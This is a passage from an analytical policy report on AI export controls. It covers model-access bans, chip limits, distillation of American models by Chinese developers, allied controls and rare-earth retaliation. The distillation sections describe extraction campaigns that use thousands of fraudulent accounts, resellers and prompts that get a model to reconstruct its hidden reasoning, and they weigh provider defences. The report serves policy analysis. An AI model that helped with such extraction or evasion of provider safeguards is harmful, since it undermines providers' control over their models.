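Allied governments got no special treatment. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO and European institutions that had been using Anthropic's models for cyber defence lost access without notice, and the European Union opened talks with the White House. French leaders called for more support for Mistral. Politicians in several countries described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure", Tom's Hardware reported. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis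 argued that the order might have been misguided but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. American users lost the models too, which supports his view.

On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejected more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and provide staff to help test them.

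### A file and a service

The 2025 classification would have controlled where the file could go but left customers free to use the model from abroad. The June order stopped those customers from using the model, even though they never had the file.

| | Having the weights | Using the model as a service |
|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | The model itself | Answers |
| Who can cut the user off | Nobody | The provider, within hours |
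| Who can see what the user does | Only the user | The provider |
| Who can remove the safeguards | The user | The provider |
| Who needs the chips | The user | The provider |

A service fits the flow model much better than a file does. Each answer takes computing time, so a customer needs a continuing supply and loses it when the provider stops. The customer keeps only the answers it already has, though a rival can learn something from them by distillation.

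The provider can also notice misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. If the group had been running its own copy of an open-weight model, no provider would have been monitoring its use.

The law had long reflected this difference. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS treated offering software for download abroad as an export, but did not count letting foreigners use it on an American server as one. The June order departed from that position and gave no reason. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would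 hardly be necessary if the department already had those powers. The withdrawal ended the restriction after 18 days but did not settle the legal question, so the department could send another company a similar letter.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried to control the spread of software before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually export only programs with short keys (the secret numbers that unlock a message). Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations.

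Export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later printed version back into working software. Foreign companies also wrote their own programs. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The U.S. government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

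Export controls on encryption probably slowed the everyday use of strong encryption, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software. The controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which exposed their visitors to eavesdropping.

Weights should be easier to control than encryption in some respects:

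- **Size.** The code for PGP fitted in a book. At 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3's 2,800 gigabytes would fill more than 900 million pages. A fast connection of one gigabit a second can still move the file in just over six hours. But if a developer lets only one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold it, copying takes 32 days, which gives the developer time to notice.
- **Independent invention.** Encryption rests on published mathematics, so a good programmer anywhere could write a strong program. A developer cannot work out a frontier model's weights from a research paper. It has to train a model.
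- **Chips.** An ordinary home computer could run PGP, whereas Kimi K3 needs a small cluster of AI chips.
- **Ageing.** A well-designed encryption program from the 1990s can still protect a message. A model from two years ago is far behind the best current ones.

These measures don't help once a developer has published the weights. Zimmermann's program spread despite controls because it was free online, and the best Chinese models are also free online.

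### What the chips still limit

Chip controls matter less to someone who already has the weights. The training run in the earlier example used 30,000 H100s, but running one copy of Kimi K3 takes at most 35.

At the black-market price of about $50,000 each, 35 H100s would cost $1.75 million. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $70 an hour. A criminal gang could afford that, and no realistic chip control would find so small a group of machines.

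Some harmful uses need only one copy of a model's weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tested the best public models on a simulated attack on a company's network, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65. No public model had completed the attack when they reported this in March 2026, but Kimi K3 completed a similar one in July.

A government that wants to use AI throughout its economy or armed forces needs chips in proportion to that use. CSIS made this point about China in early 2025, after DeepSeek showed how good a Chinese model could be. Moonshot's experience supports it, since the company had the weights of Kimi K3 and still had to turn away subscribers.

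The same shortage would limit the use of a stolen model. The thief would save the cost of training and could retrain the model for new tasks with relatively little computing. But if China stole the best American model tomorrow, it could run that model only on chips it already had, most of which are being used for other work.

A stolen model would also lose value as competitors released better ones. If open-weight models stay three to six months behind the leading closed models, anyone could soon download an equally good model. That matters a lot to a company that stole the model to win customers, but less to a group that wanted help with a biological weapon, because the old model could still provide that help.

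## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer can do this without downloading or stealing the teacher's weights, by asking it questions and training the student on the answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese developers that distil American models without the sellers' permission.

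### How a student learns from a teacher

The term comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A language model gives each possible next word a probability. In the original method, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities match the teacher's, by minimising

loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

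Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum is over all possible words.

A closed model's customers usually see only the words of its answers, not the probabilities behind them. The algorithm then minimises −ln q(w) for each word w in the teacher's answer. Averaged over very many answers, this is equivalent to training on the probabilities, but it takes far more examples. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, a student trained only on answers needs dozens of them to learn what it could have learned at once from the probabilities.

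Distilling a closed model takes roughly five steps:

1. The developer collects questions about the tasks it wants the student to learn.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code they contain.
4. It trains the student, which is already a working language model, to predict the remaining answers word by word.
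5. It improves the student with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and the algorithm rewards success.

In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

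Distillation differs from stealing weights because the weights never leave the provider's computers. A distiller needs a decent model to start from and gets only a partial imitation, whereas a thief gets the whole model at once. Distillation is also harder than theft to distinguish from ordinary use, since a single distillation request can look the same as an ordinary one. The sign of distillation is tens of thousands of similar requests about a few valuable skills.

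### What the student gets

DeepSeek published a test of this in which it distilled its own R1 model into smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores. Active weights are the weights a model uses to process each piece of text.

| Model | Active weights | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
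| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher, and the smallest scored less than half as high as the teacher on both tests. These results are probably better than a rival could get from a closed model, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on. Distilled models also tend to do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on others. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, are often worse at recalling facts than its larger models.

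The imitation step takes very little compute. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a student with 32 billion weights needs

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about 22 days. Producing the teacher's answers takes far more chips, but those chips belong to the American provider. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens of answers would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of the $140 million cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

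The developer still needs a lot of compute to train the student before the imitation step and to improve it afterwards. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer approach the leading models with several times less compute overall, though probably not ten times less, and stresses that the evidence is patchy. In one of its examples, the open model Olmo 3 beat its open rivals with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the method, so it reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six.

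### The evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude models. In June, the company told two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

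| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | June 2026 |

In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says a typical dataset for this kind of training has around a million questions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are well short of that. MiniMax and Alibaba could have filled several such datasets, although a single question can take many exchanges if it involves a long coding task.

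Anthropic attributed the campaigns partly through internet addresses and details of the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from learning from Claude, and outsiders cannot check its logs. But OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, and Google described one with 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

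Chinese researchers have also described the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). These reviews are strong evidence that distillation is common in China, but they do not show how much it has contributed to the best Chinese models.

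On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

The advisory lists teacher and student models but does not show its evidence, and some details are questionable. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model came out until later in 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for others to use and adapt. These problems make the lists a poor guide to which model learned from which, though they don't disprove the general accusation.

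The most contested accusation is that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made it in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked about training a frontier model in 15 days.

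That reply leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first on sale. It also rebuts a stronger claim than necessary, since a developer can add new examples late in training without starting again. Still, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3, because so much work follows the first round of imitation.

### China's defence

The day after the advisory, China's Commerce Ministry, 商务部 (2026), said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and accused Washington of using security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

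The ministry has a point that distillation is common practice. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model. But Moonshot publishes its models for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access in China at all. The ministry considers such regional restrictions unfair, but an objection to the terms does not excuse opening thousands of accounts under false pretences.

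It is less clear whether distillation breaks any law. Shen reports that critics of the accusation against Moonshot point out that a model's output is not copyrighted. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the US government to treat extracting a model's abilities as industrial espionage, but concedes that existing law does not cleanly cover everything it calls stealing. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, a US official told Reuters.

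### Main cause or one of several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Suppose distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of k, and better algorithms reduce it for everyone by a factor of g each year. Losing distillation would then set the follower back by ln(k) / ln(g) years, according to the earlier formula for training compute.

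| Compute saved by distillation | Added lag if g = 3 | Added lag if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 20 months | 12 months |

If the saving is threefold, losing it could at least double the lag of the best open-weight models, which is now measured in months. So distillation could be very important even if the official is wrong to call it the main cause.

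The table assumes no substitute, but the follower could use an open-weight model as the teacher. Lambert says that open research projects have struggled to benefit from the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model often works better. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because the big technology companies have plenty of their own data. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from leading models are a very good way to start training a model to reason, but argues that Chinese progress would not slow massively without them.

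Anthropic's counts are some evidence that distillation isn't the main cause. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, yet Moonshot has the better model. The counts cover only one provider, and the quality of the questions may matter more than their number. Still, what a developer does with the answers seems at least as important as how many it gets.

### The provider's service as a chokepoint

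Claude's provider is a weaker chokepoint than it looks, even though every answer from Claude comes from a computer running Claude. Like TSMC, the provider wants to refuse only a few customers and can't see where its product goes afterwards. The answers are also as easy to copy as weights, so one company can buy them once and use them to train any number of student models, or sell them to others.

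Distillers reach American models mainly through resellers, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". A reseller opens many accounts with the American provider, directly or through cloud platforms, and passes along its customers' requests, acting as a hub for rerouting. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

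A distiller that loses an account also keeps every answer it has already received, whereas a smuggler who loses a server has to buy another. Suppose an account costs $20 to set up and lasts for 1,000 exchanges, or 2 cents per exchange. If the provider finds the account twice as fast, after 500 exchanges, the cost rises to 4 cents. Collecting 10 million exchanges would then cost $400,000 instead of $200,000, which would hardly discourage a developer with a billion-dollar budget.

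Providers have several defences, and each has a cost for honest users:

| Defence | What it can do | Main weakness | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Make false accounts dearer and slower to open | The reseller may pass the check | Less privacy, and delays for students and small firms |
| Usage limits | Slow collection through any one account | The work can be spread over many accounts | Heavy users run out |
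| Hidden reasoning | Remove the most useful part of the answer | Distillers ask the model to write its reasoning out again | Users cannot check how it reached an answer |
| Altered answers | Make the collected data less useful | The provider must first recognise the distiller | Anyone wrongly suspected gets worse answers |

Usage limits look weak against the largest known campaign. Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average about 26 a day for each of the 25,000 accounts, which is as many as an ordinary programmer might send. To notice the campaign, a provider has to compare accounts, looking for shared payment methods, matching schedules and repeated questions. The agencies also want providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find, because a distiller can spread its requests over all of them.

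Hiding a model's reasoning probably does more to hinder distillation. Lambert says answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, and Anthropic has caught DeepSeek and Moonshot trying to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning.

The agencies recommend that providers "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers. This risks giving honest customers worse answers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It flags 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so about four in five of the people getting worse answers are honest, and they may not find out. The detector would have to flag no more than one in 10,000 honest accounts to bring the honest share of flagged accounts down to about 4%.

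A provider could also keep its best model from the public. No distiller could then learn from it, but the provider would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next one.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

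Someone who only copies has to wait, as Soviet computer makers waited for IBM, but the wait can be very short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

A student can also give better answers than its teacher usually does. Suppose the teacher has a 40% chance of solving each hard problem in a set. If the developer asks for five solutions to each problem and keeps only those that pass a check, it gets at least one correct solution for 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%, of the problems. The developer can also use several teachers and take each one's answers in its best subject.

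Reinforcement learning is a stronger reason to doubt the word "never". Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, the student can learn from its own attempts, so the teacher's ability doesn't limit how good it becomes. Lambert says this training accounts for a growing share of a model's final performance. A follower can therefore catch up cheaply through distillation, then try to get ahead through reinforcement learning.

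To do that, it needs chips for reinforcement learning and for the experiments behind new methods. The leading developers are doing the same work with more chips and better models, and Epoch AI thinks a company with a tenth of their compute probably can't make up the difference. A Chinese developer that stays behind for lack of compute could overtake the developers whose models it copies if the shortage ended.

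## Allies, retaliation and the cost of keeping controls in place

Chinese developers stay short of chips only while several governments keep blocking sales. In the interdiction game, the interdictor's budget was the number of links it could close. In practice, each government is also limited by the sales its companies lose, the need for consent from allies whose companies are part of the same cut, and the harm the target can do in return. Enforcement costs little by comparison, at about $55 million a year for BIS.

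Joining export controls costs an ally more when other allies have already joined. Suppose three countries make a machine that China would spend $12 billion a year on. If all three sell, each earns $4 billion, so the first country to refuse gives up $4 billion. Once two have refused, the third could earn the whole $12 billion if it can make enough machines, so it would give up three times as much as the first by joining them.

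### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies dealt with this problem through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, calls it an informal organisation. The members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use technology, which each government enforced under its own laws.

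Every member had to agree to add an item, so the lists could be no stricter than the most reluctant member would accept. Any member could also block an exception, which a government usually needed before it could sell a listed item. Under a 1951 law, the United States also threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but this mattered less once Western Europe no longer needed the aid.

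The best-known breach of CoCom's rules came from companies that deceived their own governments. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the controllers. CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, both companies obtained licences by telling officials that the goods were of a lower specification. CoCom had no inspectors of its own to check such claims.

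The first contract was worth about $17 million. A smoother propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to track, and by one account the Pentagon discovered the sale after noticing quieter Soviet submarines. By another account, the sale was exposed when an employee of a trading company wrote to CoCom. The submarines had been getting quieter since the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, so the sale probably sped up an improvement already under way. Congress responded to the sale by banning imports from the responsible companies for several years, and Japan increased its penalties for illegal exports.

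CoCom survived that scandal. When a delegation from the US National Academies visited Europe in spring 1990, almost nobody it met wanted to abolish the controls, although most agreed that the threat had diminished. The members disbanded CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and lets each government decide for itself what to license, so it is little use for controls aimed at one particular country.

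### Four allies today

The United States has instead relied on separate arrangements with the countries that matter most for AI chips:

| | What it supplies | How it takes part | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | No EUV sales to China, and limits on some older machines since 2023 | Other deep-ultraviolet machines, and servicing |
| Japan | Other chipmaking machines and materials | Its own controls, including on spare parts and upgrades | Servicing |
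| South Korea | HBM | Mostly through US rules that apply to Korean products | Korean companies own large memory factories in China |
| Taiwan | Chip fabrication | US rules on TSMC, and its own licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since 2025 | Front companies, such as the one that ordered Huawei's dies |

The gap in servicing dates from October 2022, when US toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced chip factories. According to *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), Dutch and Japanese companies had to withdraw only staff with US passports. Those companies argue that Chinese engineers trained on the machines would soon replace their own staff, and that foreign toolmakers would no longer see what the factories were doing.

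Unlike the Netherlands and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were not among the 33 partner countries that the December 2024 rules exempted from some US controls on foreign-made equipment. Their participation depends less on their own laws than on how far US law reaches.

The MATCH Act, a bill senators introduced in April 2026, would extend that reach. It targets what they call "chokepoint" equipment, according to *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), published by Sen. Kim's office. Allies would have 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American controls to foreign machines that use US software, technology or components. The threat is serious because ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

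Supporters of the bill say the present arrangement penalises American toolmakers by holding them to stricter rules than their foreign competitors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry calls such measures "unacceptable between partners". China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and is expected to provide about 20% in 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

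ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. This backfire argument is fairly weak for lithography, because China is already trying hard to replace ASML's machines. The Dutch objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. Washington can probably force ASML to comply this time, but it would then need the Dutch government's help to find front companies and inspect exports, and the Dutch could do that work slowly if they resented the pressure.

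### China's chokepoint

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). If China stopped selling, the other refiners would have to increase their output more than tenfold to replace what it supplies.

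China has restricted these and other minerals in steps:

- **December 2024.** The day after BIS announced its controls on HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.
- **April 2025.** China began to require licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, during a dispute over US tariffs. Ford stopped a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets.
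- **October 2025.** China added five more rare earths, and for the first time claimed control over foreign products made with Chinese ones. The United States has long used the same method for chips.

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and in November 2025 each side suspended some of its measures for a year. China paused the October controls and the ban on the three minerals, but kept requiring licences for the first seven rare earths. The United States cut one of its tariffs and suspended port fees on Chinese ships and BIS's Affiliates Rule. That rule, issued in September 2025, had extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they owned at least half of.

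The published settlement did not cover the limits on AI chips. But the Affiliates Rule would have closed one of the easiest ways around an export blacklist, buying through a subsidiary that is not on it. China therefore used its chokepoint to weaken enforcement of US controls without having to get the controls repealed.

Retaliation has not stopped new US rules. On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the October controls by two months, until 10 January 2027 (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A week later BIS released its rule on overseas data centres. China still extended its suspension of the mineral ban later that month, to 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Both dates fall before 17 February, when existing data centres need licences,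 so China can threaten to let the pauses lapse while the US is still deciding how strictly to apply the rule.

### The H20, the H200 and lost sales

The United States has also changed its mind about how many sales it is willing to lose. When it restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer sell. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 again in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it.

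In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the much faster H200, with a charge of 25%. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips go from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the charge as an import tariff, and then on to China. The US government approved ten Chinese buyers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company.

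Beijing then became the tighter limit. The table combines James's figure with those in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources:

| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US allowance for ten companies | Up to 1 million |
| Imports Beijing might approve | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
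| Obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales are hard to reconcile with the figure of 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, they amount to only 96,000 chips, and Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries as negligible in July. Either many of the stored chips came through other channels or the figure is too high.

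Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia argues that sales keep Chinese programmers dependent on its software and that the revenue pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Opponents reply that Chinese developers lack compute most, so selling it to them gives away the American lead.

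The argument about research depends on whether Nvidia can sell every chip it makes to other customers. While it can, refusing a Chinese order costs it only the difference between what the Chinese buyer and the next customer would pay. If demand weakened, it would lose the whole profit on the sale. Nvidia can also still sell weaker products in China that the export rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

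China's import limits weaken the argument that selling it chips creates dependence. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but wanted them to run the finished models mainly on Chinese chips. China would then get Nvidia's chips for training, which its own chips do worst, while reserving much of the remaining market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. Selling on those terms strengthens Chinese developers without making them very dependent.

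The sales could still add a lot to China's computing power. If all 600,000 stored H200s reached Chinese data centres, they would add about one and a half times as much computing power as CNAS expected Huawei to produce in 2026, or about two thirds of Epoch AI's higher estimate. For now, Beijing is keeping the chips out, which has part of the effect that US export controls were meant to have. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier.

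### Satellite navigation as a test of exit

China's refusal to buy chips it badly needs makes more sense as an exit, in which a user accepts losses to stop depending on a supplier. Satellite navigation is a useful precedent because several countries moved away from the US Global Positioning System (GPS) at different speeds. The US military runs GPS and lets anyone use it for free. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and even after that it could deny the signal to an enemy in a war zone.

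Russia already had its own system, GLONASS, but had let most of it fail for lack of money in the 1990s. China reportedly blamed a loss of GPS for losing track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996. Europe faced no such threat, but its governments did not want their transport and industry to rely on a foreign military. All three built or restored a system:

| System | Decision | Worldwide service | Years |
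|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Russia), restored | 2001 | 2011 | 10 |
| Galileo (European Union) | 2002 | 2016 | 14 |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | 2020 | 26 |

The United States tried to reassure other GPS users by ending its deliberate degradation of the civilian signal in 2000 and announcing in 2007 that its next satellites would be unable to degrade it. The other projects continued anyway. Countries also pursued them for prestige and to give work to domestic industry, so fear of losing GPS does not explain all of the spending. Still, Washington never cut Europe off from GPS, which suggests that a chokepoint can lead users to build alternatives even if nobody closes it.

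Ending reliance on GPS still took between 10 and 26 years, and the United States kept most of its advantage during that time. GPS has also kept most of its users, because a modern phone combines signals from several systems. But the United States can no longer leave Russian and Chinese forces without satellite navigation by switching off GPS.

An AI chip is harder to replace than a navigation signal because the replacement has to keep up with newer technology. A satellite system built to the standard of 2000 can still be used to find a location, but a chip equal to the best of 2000 would be useless for AI. A chokepoint that lasts ten years is enough if the next five years of AI matter most.

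### When use wears a chokepoint out

Suppose a country would lose $20 billion if its supplier cut it off, and its own alternative would cost $3 billion a year more than buying abroad. The alternative is worth building if the country thinks the chance of a cut-off in any year is above

3 / 20 = 15%

A country that puts the chance of being cut off at 5% keeps buying from the supplier. One cut-off might raise its estimate to 25%, and it starts to build an alternative. In this model, the first cut-off does most of the damage to the supplier's position, because by the second the customer is already leaving. After the first, the supplier therefore has a reason to use the chokepoint again before the alternative is ready.

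A customer that was cut off may come back if the supplier starts selling again. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and reduced its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. But prices collapsed once Chinese exports recovered, and Molycorp, which owned the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China still dominated the market when it used the same chokepoint a decade later.

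Governments have since learned to protect alternative suppliers from cheap imports. In 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed a minimum price for ten years to MP Materials, which now owns that mine. Beijing's limits on the H200 similarly protect Huawei. A chokepoint therefore loses its effect faster than it did in 2010, because reopening the supply no longer ruins the competitors that the closure created.

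Holding back on controls therefore gains the United States little with China, which is already spending money to replace American technology. It matters more with allies, most of which are not doing so. When the United States put commercial satellites under its weapons-export rules in 1999, a European manufacturer responded by advertising and selling satellites as free of American parts. The MATCH Act would give ASML a similar reason to replace its American components, although light sources for lithography are much harder to replace than most satellite parts.

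The June 2026 order that cut allies off from Anthropic's models carries the same risk. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool their computing and keep open-weight models in reserve. They think few countries can train frontier models, because the cost of the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. But a European company that fears losing access to Claude can download a Chinese model today, if it can accept one a few months behind, instead of waiting 14 years for a European replacement.
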